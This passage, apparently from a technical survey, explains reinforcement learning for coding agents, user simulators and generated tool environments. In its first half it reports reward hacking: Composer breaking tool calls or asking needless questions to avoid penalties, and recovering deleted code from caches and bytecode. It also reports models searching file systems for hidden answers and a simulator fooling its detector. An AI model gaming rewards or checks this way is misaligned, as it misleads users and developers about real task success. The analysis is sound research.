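A discarded call gets a reward of 0, while an attempt with success rate *p* gets 2*p* − 1 on average, so breaking the call is the better choice whenever the model is more likely to fail than to succeed. In Tab's reward, the zero for doing nothing was deliberate, because a programmer who gets no suggestion can keep typing. But when a user asks Composer to fix a bug and it breaks the call instead, the bug is still there.

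Discarded examples aren't used in updates, so training could not have reinforced the broken calls directly. A more likely explanation is that penalties made genuine attempts at hard tasks less probable, which made broken calls more probable because the probabilities of all the model's options sum to 1. Comparing several attempts at the same task would have removed most of this effect, because the advantages within a group sum to zero, but a live request provides only one attempt. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

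The second hack was harder to remove because asking for clarification is often useful. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it could avoid losing that part by asking the user a question instead of writing code. It learned to put off risky edits this way. The reward never discouraged further questions, and Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have dropped steeply if they had left the reward unchanged.

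A small penalty for each question is one possible remedy. With the same illustrative rewards and a penalty of 0.2, attempting the edit is better than asking when 2*p* − 1 is above −0.2, or when the chance of success is above 40 percent. But the penalty would also discourage questions about ambiguous requests. Cursor says only that it changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

### Feature deletion in Composer 2.5

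Cursor trained Composer 2.5, which it released in May 2026, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the model had begun to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected harder tasks and created new ones during the run.

One method is feature deletion, which Reflection also uses. An agent deletes one feature from a project with a large set of tests and keeps the rest working. In a calendar program, for example, it might remove the ability to export appointments. Composer then rebuilds the feature, and the tests that cover it provide the reward. The surrounding code is real, so the rebuilt feature has to fit the project's existing design. But the request is synthetic, and the tests don't measure whether a user would have liked the result.

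Deleted code can leave traces. In one Python project, a type checker, which looks for mismatched kinds of data, had left a cache of saved results. Composer worked out the cache's format and found the signature of a deleted function (its name, inputs and outputs). In another case, it found Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, and converted it back into readable code to reconstruct the interface of an outside software library.

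A model that recovers a function's signature must still write the function, and the tests may require a name that the task never mentions. Some of this searching might therefore compensate for an incomplete task description, but it also makes the task easier than its designers intended. Clearing the Git history would not have removed either file. Cursor found both cases with monitoring tools that use AI agents to examine rollouts.

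Composer 2.5 also received more precise feedback. In a rollout with hundreds of tool calls, one call to a tool that doesn't exist has almost no effect on the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint where the mistake happened, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates the model's probabilities for its next words with the hint in place. It then trains the model to move towards those probabilities without the hint, on that turn only. The company used this method for coding style and communication as well as for mistakes with tools.

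### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training, because a model can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users still need their work done and will react badly if it isn't. They say each attempted hack therefore helps reveal a flaw in the training system.

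Their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in both live hacks it did not. A user who received a broken tool call was probably annoyed, but Cursor had discarded the example. The company noticed the unnecessary questions by monitoring Composer's behaviour, much as it noticed the recovered files in simulation. Users' reactions can contain evidence of cheating, but developers still have to look for it outside the reward.

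One clear advantage of live work is that many requests have no existing answer to find. When a user wants to add a new feature, there is no deleted copy of it to recover. Habits learned in simulation may persist anyway. In the SWE-bench Pro audit that Jain describes, Composer 2.5's score fell further than any other model's when Cursor blocked access to known fixes.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested frontier coding models on unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly all the models still tried to recover the answers, mostly on the hardest problems. They searched the repository's history and then the rest of the file system for newer code or hidden tests. Gui argues that models learn this shortcut in training environments that leak answers. The results fit that explanation, but testing finished models can't establish where they learned the shortcut.

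Users might not object to some of this behaviour. In ordinary work, copying a published fix is often the quickest correct solution. Copying counts as cheating on a benchmark because the score is meant to measure whether the model can solve the problem itself.

A more serious objection is that users sometimes accept edits that are wrong. Suppose users keep every correct edit. One model is correct 80 percent of the time, and its mistakes are easy to see, so users keep only 20 percent of its faulty edits. Overall, they keep 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 84 percent, of its edits. Another model is correct only 70 percent of the time, but its mistakes are hard to see, and users keep 70 percent of them. They keep 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 91 percent, of its edits, so a reward for acceptance would favour the worse model. This error is a bias, so larger batches would not remove it.

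Whether code remains in the project is a better signal of its quality than whether the user accepts it, because the user has had time to find faults. But Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for years. Code can also survive because nobody looks at it again. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, and a user in a hurry will probably notice fewer problems than the maintainers did.

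Users are better judges of what they experience directly, such as a confusing explanation, a slow response or an edit they never asked for. Tests rarely measure these. Live reactions are therefore a more convincing reward for how Composer works with people than for correct code.

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, working in the background for hours. Users will then respond less often, and each cycle will take longer. But their responses should be more informative, because they will be judging a finished result instead of a single edit.

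Cursor's next major model, Grok 4.5, used its users' data differently. *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, describes training the model with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers and agents work together. For reinforcement learning, engineers specified difficult problems and how to check the solutions, and groups of agents built the environments. The training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code, which gave Grok 4.5 an unfair advantage on CursorBench. Cursor had designed that benchmark around private work partly to keep its answers out of training data.

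## Conversation agents trained with simulated users

Cursor trains on the reactions of its live users, but few developers have enough users to do this. Developers of customer-service agents and chat assistants therefore often use a user simulator, a language model that writes the user's side of the conversation. Such simulators became common in benchmarks, and *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes how developers have begun to use them in reinforcement learning as well.

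### How a language model plays the user

The simulated user is usually an ordinary chat model prompted to play the role. In tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer service for an airline and a retailer, each task gives this model written instructions describing the customer's goal and constraints, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent has the company's policy and tools for changing a database of bookings or orders. It can't see the customer's instructions, so it has to find out what the customer wants by talking to them. At the end, a program checks the state of the database and, on some tasks, whether the agent's replies contained a required piece of text.

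Prompts for open-ended chat work in a similar way. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses one that gives the model a goal and the conversation so far. The model summarises the assistant's latest answer, reasons about what a user would do next, and writes the message. The prompt's guidelines are to stay in character, leave out details at first and make occasional mistakes, such as misspelling a word. The model ends the conversation with a special signal once it has met its goal or concluded that the assistant can't help. Many of these guidelines conflict with the model's earlier training to write clear and helpful messages.

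### The user as part of the environment

When an agent's action is a message, the environment's next state includes the user's reply, so the user is part of the rule that determines what happens next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, accordingly treat a user's reply like the page that loads after a click or the output of a command. In symbols, the user's next message is a random draw

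*u*ₜ₊₁ ~ *P*(· | *z*, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

where *z* is the user's goal, *o*ₜ is the conversation up to the user's latest message and *a*ₜ is the agent's reply. The agent sees everything here except *z*. Replacing a person with a simulator changes *P*, and with it the conversations that the agent learns from, even if the reward stays the same.

Suppose an agent should ask for an order number before it looks up a purchase. If the simulated customer always gives the number in the first message, the agent can earn the full reward without learning to ask. *UserProxyBench* warns of the same problem when a simulator invents facts or ends the conversation early. The agent is no longer doing the intended task, but the reward doesn't show this.

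The simulation lemma gives only a loose bound here, because two people rarely write the same message, so the one-step error for exact wording is close to 1. Most differences in wording don't change what an agent has to do, but to find the ones that do, researchers need real users to attempt the same tasks.

### The same tasks with real people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) ran tau-bench with people in place of its simulated customers. They recruited 451 participants through a crowd-working site and collected three conversations for each of 165 tasks. They then had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks, with the same GPT-5.2 agent and the same automatic check.

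In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and added that it had forgotten the order number. The simulated conversation took three turns and the human one took eight. The differences also appear in the averages:

| Behaviour | People | Simulator |
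|---|---|---|
| Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Turns with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Turns proposing a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers, emails and similar details per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |

People and simulators also reacted differently when something went wrong. In a task about a New York to Chicago trip, the agent had trouble finding the right booking. The human customer became blunt and repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, apologised, then told the agent to add three bags to a booking for a different route. The averages are weaker evidence of this difference because the researchers counted certain words and phrases in all turns, not just those that followed a mistake.

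The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulators. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make the tasks easier by volunteering information and continuing to cooperate when the agent makes mistakes. This is plausible for most of the general-purpose models used as simulators. However, the agent succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to behave like people than it did with actual people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' poor understanding of the instructions.

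A realistic success rate doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour. The researchers therefore combined six scores out of 100 into a User-Sim Index:

index = (style + information + clarification + reaction + outcomes + ratings) ÷ 6

The first four scores compare the simulator's behaviour with people's. If a feature has the value *m* for the simulator and *h* for people, its score is 100 × 2 × min(*m*, *h*) ÷ (*m* + *h*). GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. The outcome score compares the agent's success rates on tasks of similar difficulty, and the last score compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent.

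Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's success rates as closely as one group of people matched another, but its index was only 60.3 because its behavior was very different from theirs.

Newer models seem to be even easier for agents to serve when they play the customer. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) reports success rates of 82.4 to 84.4 percent for an agent running on GPT-5.5, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash as the customer. It compares this with 63.6 percent when people played the customer, but Zhou and colleagues obtained that same figure with an agent running on the older GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* reused it, part of the gap comes from the better agent.

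*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran tau-bench's retail tasks with real users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An agent trained with simulated users could therefore improve for the customers they resemble but not for others.

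The participants at Carnegie Mellon were also acting. None of them stood to lose a flight or a refund, so they may have given up sooner or complained less than real customers would. All lived in the United States, and 89 percent spoke mainly English. The researchers also used a language model to remove conversations in which participants played their parts badly, which may have excluded some of the more erratic customers. The human figures are still a better reference than another simulator.

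### Three verdicts on the same conversations

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed the task and rated qualities such as its efficiency and how human it seemed. Zhou and colleagues compared these answers with tau-bench's check and with GPT-5.1's ratings of the same conversations.

People rated 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33 percent of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were therefore about as likely to report success after a fail as after a pass. They also rated the agent's other qualities nearly the same in both groups.

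If the check passed 63.6 percent of the 495 conversations and we treat the person's verdict as the truth, the check's false acceptance rate, *a*, is about 0.66 and its false rejection rate, *b*, is about 0.38. The slope in the earlier formula for faulty graders, 1 − *a* − *b*, is then about −0.04, so training on the check would do almost nothing to raise the share of users who say that the agent succeeded.

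But customers can't see the database, so they may believe the agent refunded the correct amount when it didn't. Sometimes the agent is also right to refuse what a customer asks for. The survey had a separate answer for clearly explained refusals, and the check passed 81 percent of the conversations in which people chose it. The 33 percent of disputed passes may include many of these conversations. A company would want its agent to follow the policy even when this disappoints a customer, and the check measures that better than a satisfaction survey does.

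Some of the disagreement comes from known faults in the benchmark. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of tau-bench's airline tasks and 6 percent of its retail tasks. If the agent should refuse a refund and the task requires no particular text, leaving the database unchanged counts as success. A check can also reject a correct answer. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, in which a customer cancels two bookings and asks what their other flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the check required the text "1628".

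These faults are the same whether a person or a model plays the customer, so they are unlikely to explain much of the gap in success rates. But they make the automatic check look worse against people's verdicts than a repaired check would.

GPT-5.1 had a different bias. It rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher than people did on a scale from 0 to 2, and it gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. Its overall score was also higher, by 18 percent of the scale, but it rated task completion slightly lower than people did. Using these ratings as a reward would do little to make the agent sound less robotic, because GPT-5.1 already rates it as natural.

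### Changing only the simulator

Zhou and colleagues tested a finished agent, so their study can't show what an agent learns from an unrealistic simulated user. Suh and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this by training copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with GRPO and changing only the simulator each copy talked to.

All the simulators in the main experiment started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One simply played a user according to the prompt described earlier. The researchers fine-tuned another on about 269,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's models. A language model summarised what each person had wanted, and the simulator learned to predict the person's next message from that summary and the conversation so far. It also learned when people end a conversation.

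No program can check whether a blog post suits its readers, so the reward came from LLM judges. Two models scored each finished conversation of up to five turns from 0 to 10, and the reward was the average of their scores. The judges were given the user's goal, but the assistant wasn't. Every copy trained with the same judges, so bias in the judges can't by itself explain a difference between the copies.

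The researchers then recruited 283 people, who each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Two anonymous assistants answered every message side by side. The participant chose the better answer, and the conversation continued from there for at least five turns.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing model, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9 |
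| Trained with fitted simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with fitted simulator, against trained with role-playing model | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1 |

Training with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score from the judges from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when that model played the user, but people didn't prefer the trained assistant to the untrained version. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored almost the same with the role-playing user, at 88.7. When the fitted simulator played the user, the assistant trained with the role-playing model scored 72.9 and the one trained with the fitted simulator scored 82.5. A developer who tests an assistant only with the simulator used in training could miss the problem.

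Conversations with the fitted simulator began with a real person's first message, while the role-playing model wrote its own. The 57.3 percent win rate in the human study therefore does not separate the effect of real openings from the effect of fitting the simulator to real conversations.

### Openings, personas, scale and type of task

To separate these effects, Suh and colleagues used WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 difficult conversations from WildChat. An assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and LLM judges that had no part in the training compare that reply with a checklist.

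| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-playing, invented opening | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, real opening | 59.9% |
| Role-playing, real opening and personas | 61.3% |
| The same, with a newer 32-billion-parameter model | 63.3% |
| Fitted, 7 billion parameters | 67.9% |
| Fitted, 14 billion parameters | 68.4% |
| Fitted, 32 billion parameters | 75.0% |

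Real openings clearly helped. Adding personas, short descriptions that vary the simulated user's behaviour (for example by making one user impatient), helped so little that the difference could be chance. The assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter fitted simulator still beat the one trained with real openings and personas 58.5 percent of the time, so fitting the simulator helped beyond what those two additions did. WildBench may favour the assistant trained with the fitted simulator, since both the benchmark and the simulator's training data come from WildChat, but the writing tasks in the human study did not give it that advantage.

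Zhou and colleagues had even less success with a persona that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after mistakes. Polite expressions fell from 44 to 28 percent of its turns, closer to the 11 percent for people on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the 6 percent for people, and its User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested one prompt on 50 tasks, so a better prompt might work. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar limit for simulated search users, who wrote 37.5 words per message while real users wrote 12.8. Changing the model's weights closed the gap in behaviour, but prompting did not.

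Using a larger or newer model to role-play the user did not improve the assistant by a statistically significant amount, while the largest fitted simulator produced a clearly better assistant. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently but not more like a person. A larger fitted model predicts real users' messages better, so the assistant trains on messages closer to theirs. The Carnegie Mellon results partly agree with these findings, since more capable models outside the GPT family were not reliably better simulators.

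The results also depended on the type of task. In creative writing, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist than the one trained with the plain role-playing model, and in editing 10.2 points more. The two assistants did not differ significantly in maths and coding. Those tasks usually have a correct answer, so success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user. A realistic simulated user therefore seems to matter most for tasks that are hardest to reward with an automatic check.

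Participants described the assistant trained with the fitted simulator as more personal and better at following the conversation, though some found it long-winded. They often said the other trained assistant was stiff and used too many bullet points. The judges' preferences may have encouraged some of these traits in both assistants.

### Keeping a fitted simulator on task

Fitted simulators did badly in the Carnegie Mellon study. UserLM-8B, which was also trained on WildChat, scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The two studies are compatible because they test simulators on different tasks. A simulated user who wants help with a story can change direction and the conversation still works, but a simulated tau-bench customer who gives the wrong booking number makes the task impossible. Suh and colleagues warn that their simulator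 would struggle with tau-bench because it was trained on short summaries of what people wanted rather than long, exact instructions.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) counts a conversation as valid if it conveys at least 80 percent of the user's goal, ends properly, avoids basic errors such as copying out the instructions, and is classified as human-written by at least one of three detectors. By this standard, 80.2 percent of real conversations were valid. Among simulated conversations, the figure was 6.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which mostly failed to sound human, and 14.1 percent for the Berkeley simulator, which often left out parts of the goal.

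Their own simulator, UserLM-2.0, reached 46.2 percent. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on WildChat and then trained it with reinforcement learning, using the reward

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + ending)

Quality is 1 if the conversation avoids the basic errors and 0 otherwise, so a conversation with such an error gets a reward of 0. Coverage is the share of the goal that the simulator conveyed. Naturalness is 1 if a detector classifies the messages as human and 0 otherwise. The last term rewards ending the conversation at the right time.

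The simulator itself could hack this reward. With a fixed detector, it learned within 75 training steps to write much longer messages in fewer turns, which fooled that detector but not others. Only 11.3 percent of its conversations passed the final test for naturalness, compared with 42.0 percent without naturalness in the reward. Using LLM judges instead of the fixed detector gave only 14.0 or 24.5 percent, depending on how they scored. Retraining the detector every 25 steps raised the figure to 71.8 percent. Even then, a detector trained on UserLM-2.0's messages gave them an average probability of only 9.4 percent of being human. The simulator also still had trouble with complicated requests, and only 12.6 percent of its conversations were valid when a goal had seven parts.

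Phan and colleagues tried to train a simulator to imitate the ways real users can be difficult. They fine-tuned it on human conversations, including 2,155 in which people had recorded why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. From these notes they identified 13 difficult behaviours, such as adding requirements halfway through or judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned. They then trained the simulator further on these behaviours in customer-support scenarios.

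Agents trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 points across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They did better with each of nine simulated users that neither group had trained with. No people took part in this test. In the Berkeley experiment, results with unfamiliar simulators matched people's preferences, but that is only one experiment.

### Synthetic users made from real conversations

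A fitted simulator is synthetic, since a model writes its messages, but real conversations determine what those messages are like. It can also restart the same conversation as often as GRPO needs, which a live user can't do. Even the role-playing simulators at Berkeley worked from goals that real people had brought to a chatbot. In the Carnegie Mellon study, by contrast, real people pursued invented goals in an invented database. Who wrote the user's messages made the difference, and calling either setting simply real or synthetic would hide that.

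A simulator fitted to real data is also limited by that data. The chats behind the Berkeley simulator date from April 2023 to May 2024, when people were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As an assistant improves, its conversations become less like those chats, and the simulator has to extrapolate how people would respond. Suh and colleagues checked for this by testing assistants with another simulator, fitted to separate chats that mostly involved newer models. The assistant trained with the original fitted simulator still scored highest, with 82.8 points against 76.8 for the next best.

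They also suggest starting rollouts partway through real conversations and simulating only a few turns, so that the simulator's errors have less time to build up. But the assistant would then have less chance to learn strategies that help later in the conversation, such as asking a question early on.

Companies with large archives of support conversations have the best data for a customer simulator, but these archives are full of names, addresses and complaints. Gul and colleagues warn that a simulator fine-tuned on such records could repeat private information. A company that fits its simulator to real customers therefore needs to protect those customers' data during training.

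## Tool-using agents trained in generated applications

A customer-service agent needs an ordering system to practise on, as well as customers. If it practised on a company's live system, it would cancel real orders thousands of times, and the damage would be hard to undo. Many services also have no interface that a program can use. Developers therefore generate artificial shopping, calendar and banking applications for agents to work in.

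Some generated applications are ordinary programs, in which code and a database determine what each action does. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 1,000 such programs called Agent World Model. In other applications, a language model replaces the program. It reads the agent's action and predicts what would appear next, much as a model can stand in for a search engine. DreamGym, described in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), works this way.

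### Cancelling an order in a generated program

Agent World Model gives GPT-5 the names of 100 popular websites as examples and has it describe 1,000 applications, some invented and some modelled on real services such as Spotify. GPT-5 then writes ten tasks for each application and builds whatever the tasks require. If one task is to cancel an order, the database needs a table of orders with a column for their status. GPT-5 fills the table with sample orders and writes a tool that changes the status. When the code fails to run, GPT-5 is given the error message and tries again, up to five times. The average application has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.

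Suppose the agent cancels order 1042. The tool changes the order's status in the database from "processing" to "cancelled" and returns a confirmation. If the agent looks up the order ten steps later, another tool reads the same row and returns "cancelled". Each rollout has its own copy of the database, so 16 rollouts can cancel the same order without affecting one another.

A program like this gives consistent results, but the results can be wrong. A real shop would normally refuse to cancel an order that has already shipped. The instructions to GPT-5 forbid error handling and any validation beyond checking data types, so a generated tool could cancel a shipped order without returning an error. An agent trained there would have no reason to check the shipping status first.

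Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 of the applications. GPT-5.1 found at least one bug in 74 percent of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found at least one in 83 percent. Many of the bugs affected only unusual inputs, but they made 14 percent of the tasks impossible by GPT-5.1's count and 11.5 percent by Claude's.

### Cancelling an order in a predicted application

DreamGym simulates environments with a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, instead of storing data such as orders in a table. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on records of agents using the real environments. At each step, it receives the task, the history of the rollout, the agent's latest action and a few similar steps from earlier rollouts. It reasons in writing about what should happen, then describes the next page as a list of buttons, links and text, leaving out the page's code and other clutter.

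If the agent clicks "Cancel" on order 1042, the simulator can write a page confirming the cancellation, but no stored record changes. When the agent later opens its list of orders, the simulator must infer from the history that order 1042 should appear as cancelled. It could omit the cancellation, change the price or invent another order. When the researchers withheld the history, GPT-4o rated the simulated experience as much less consistent.

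A sample rollout in the paper shows another kind of error. The agent has to find the message that a programmer attached to the first code change of April 2023. The simulator lists several changes and gives two of them the same number, 1144. When the agent clicks 1144, the simulator opens the correct change, reasoning that the page should show the message "so the agent can extract the answer". A simulator that chooses pages to suit the agent's goal may reward vague or mistaken clicks that would fail on a real website.

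*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes predicted tools more consistent by recording each call and its reply. If the agent makes an equivalent call later, or in another rollout of the same task, the simulator returns the recorded reply. This makes GRPO's comparisons fairer, because two attempts that take the same step get the same result.

However, the record contains only the tool, its inputs and its reply. Suppose the agent looks up order 1042, cancels it and looks it up again. The two lookups have identical inputs, so the second would also return "processing", even though the order has been cancelled. Replaying recorded replies works for fixed data, such as last Tuesday's weather, but not for data the agent has changed.

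### Grading the cancellation

For each task in Agent World Model, GPT-5 writes a function that compares the database before and after the rollout. For the cancellation, the function could report that order 1042 changed to "cancelled" and that no other order changed. A check of order 1042 alone would also reward an agent that cancelled every order in the shop.

GPT-5 then reads this report together with the rollout and judges whether the agent completed the task, partly completed it, made an error, or ran into a fault in the application. The reward is 1 for completion, 0.1 for partial completion, and 0 for the other two verdicts. A badly formed tool call ends the rollout immediately with a reward of −1.

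The judge is there because the generated checks are unreliable. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which an agent completed its task without changing the database, and a check that expected a change would have failed the agent. In a contrasting case, an agent received a misleading tool error, created a duplicate of an event, and added a session to the duplicate. Each tool call appeared to succeed, but the database showed that the original event had not changed.

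Wang and colleagues trained agents with each kind of reward. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the success rate on a customer-service benchmark was 26.4 percent when the judge read only the rollout, 29.6 percent with the code check alone, and 33.5 percent with both. Using both also gave the best result, or tied for the best, for the other model sizes and benchmarks.

DreamGym's simulator also predicts the reward, giving 1 at the last step if the agent has completed the task and 0 otherwise. No separate record exists, so if the simulator wrongly treats an order as cancelled, the mistake can affect both the page and the reward.

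In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had agents complete tasks in a simulator, then repeated the same actions in the real environment to measure how often the results matched. In one simulator of TextWorld, a text adventure game, GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time, but its actions worked only 69 percent of the time in the game itself.

Lyu and colleagues use a rubric that rewards the steps the agent takes. In one task, an online checkout keeps failing and the agent has to repair it. The rubric lists subgoals, such as checking the logs, details the agent should ask the user about, and forbidden actions, such as rebooting the system. The reward is

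reward = allowed × (share of subgoals met + share of required questions asked) ÷ 2

where "allowed" is 0 if the agent did anything forbidden and 1 otherwise. An agent that meets three of four subgoals and asks one of two required questions earns (0.75 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 0.625. If it also reboots the system, it earns nothing.

Partial credit like this lets GRPO compare attempts even when none fully succeeds. The subgoals come from a workflow that a language model wrote, adjusted to match what a strong model did when it attempted the task. But there is no actual checkout on which to test the repair, so an agent can earn full marks for following a sensible procedure even if its fix would not have worked.

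### How well generated programs transfer

Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO on 3,315 tasks from 526 of their applications. They tested the agents on three benchmarks that they had not used to generate the applications. BFCLv3 mainly tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right inputs. τ²-bench adds a telecom company to tau-bench's airline and retailer. MCP-Universe uses real online tools, including maps and financial data.

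One comparison group trained on the same tasks and tools, but with GPT-5 predicting the results instead of a program computing them. Another consisted of agents trained with EnvScaler, a separate collection of 191 generated programs that had no 14-billion-parameter agent. The scores are percentages:

| Benchmark and model size | Untrained | GPT-5 as simulator | EnvScaler | Agent World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
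| BFCLv3, 4B | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.1 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3, 8B | 53.8 | 52.5 | 36.8 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3, 14B | 61.3 | 67.7 | – | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench, 4B | 15.8 | 13.7 | 29.0 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench, 8B | 26.4 | 31.3 | 39.4 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench, 14B | 36.7 | 31.4 | – | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe, 4B | 6.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| MCP-Universe, 8B | 6.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| MCP-Universe, 14B | 8.4 | 10.6 | – | 12.3 |

Agent World Model improved every model on every benchmark, but the large gains on BFCLv3 came mostly from simple requests. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 59.6 to 80.4 percent on one group of single-turn tasks, but only from 43.9 to 45.0 percent on multi-turn tasks. Part of the gain may come from learning the format, since agents in both training and testing had to use one general tool to list the available tools and another to call them. EnvScaler's agents had probably not practised this format,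 which may help explain the 36.8.

Training also made the 8-billion-parameter model worse at recognising when not to call a tool, and its score fell from 76.4 to 70.8 percent. Wang and colleagues think this happened because their format reward penalises refusals.

EnvScaler did better on τ²-bench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the tasks behind EnvScaler may overlap with that benchmark. Their own training tasks also involve no conversation, which τ²-bench depends on. The results on MCP-Universe are the best evidence of transfer to real services, but they are low. The published percentages imply about 179 tasks, so the 8-billion-parameter agent solved roughly 12 before training and 20 after.

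Training with programs beat training with GPT-5 as the simulator in all nine rows, by between 0.6 and 13.4 points. More consistent tool results may explain part of this gain, but a database also improves the grading. When the judge in Agent World Model could read only the rollout, the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 55.5 percent on BFCLv3, 26.4 on τ²-bench and 10.6 on MCP-Universe, which is close overall to its scores after training with the simulator. Much of the benefit of a real database may therefore come from checking the final result.

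### DreamGym alone and as a warm start

Chen and colleagues tested DreamGym with three small models in three settings. WebShop is an imitation shopping site, ALFWorld sets household tasks in text, and WebArena-Lite contains working copies of several kinds of website. They compared training in the real setting, training only in DreamGym, and training in DreamGym followed by a short period in the real setting. ("Real" here means the original benchmark software, which is itself artificial.) The table gives success rates averaged over the three models:

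| Training | Steps in the real setting | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, real setting | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| GRPO, DreamGym only | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| GRPO, DreamGym then real | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |
| PPO, real setting | 80,000 | 64.1% | 67.0% | 6.3% |
| PPO, DreamGym only | 0 | 61.2% | 61.3% | 11.8% |
| PPO, DreamGym then real | 5,000 | 67.9% | 67.4% | 12.7% |

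Training with DreamGym alone came close to training in the real environment on WebShop. On ALFWorld it scored 2.1 to 8.8 points lower, with every model and both algorithms. It did better than real training on WebArena-Lite, but that baseline was weak, because training on the websites themselves worked no better than imitating recorded examples. The paper's text reports success rates above 30 percent for DreamGym on this benchmark, while its results table lists 9.1 to 14.5 percent.

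The zeros in the table apply only to the agent's own training. DreamGym's simulator had already learned from recorded steps in the real settings. With 10,000 such steps from WebShop, it could train an agent to a success rate just above 50 percent. DreamGym therefore still depends on real experience, but it reuses that experience and needs less of it.

The stronger result comes from the warm start, in which an agent practises in DreamGym before training in the real setting. With 5,000 real steps, such an agent beat one trained for 80,000 real steps without the practice in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, algorithm and benchmark. One likely reason is that an agent without this practice fails most real tasks at first, which produces many silent groups, while an agent that has practised succeeds often enough for the real rewards to be informative.

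Chen and colleagues argue that training needs experience that is varied, informative and causally sound, but not a perfectly realistic environment. The warm-start result supports this for agents that go on to train in the real environment, since they can then unlearn habits that worked only in the simulator. The lower scores on ALFWorld suggest that realism matters more when the agent trains only in simulation.

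### A thousand real and a thousand simulated trajectories

Li and colleagues compared equal amounts of real and simulated experience. They first trained simulators on GPT-4o trajectories, each the record of one rollout. They used 40,000 trajectories for each of three text-based worlds and 70,000 for WebShop. The Qwen simulator then predicted the exact next state more than 98 percent of the time in both ALFWorld and SciWorld, a world of simple science experiments, and 79 percent of the time in WebShop.

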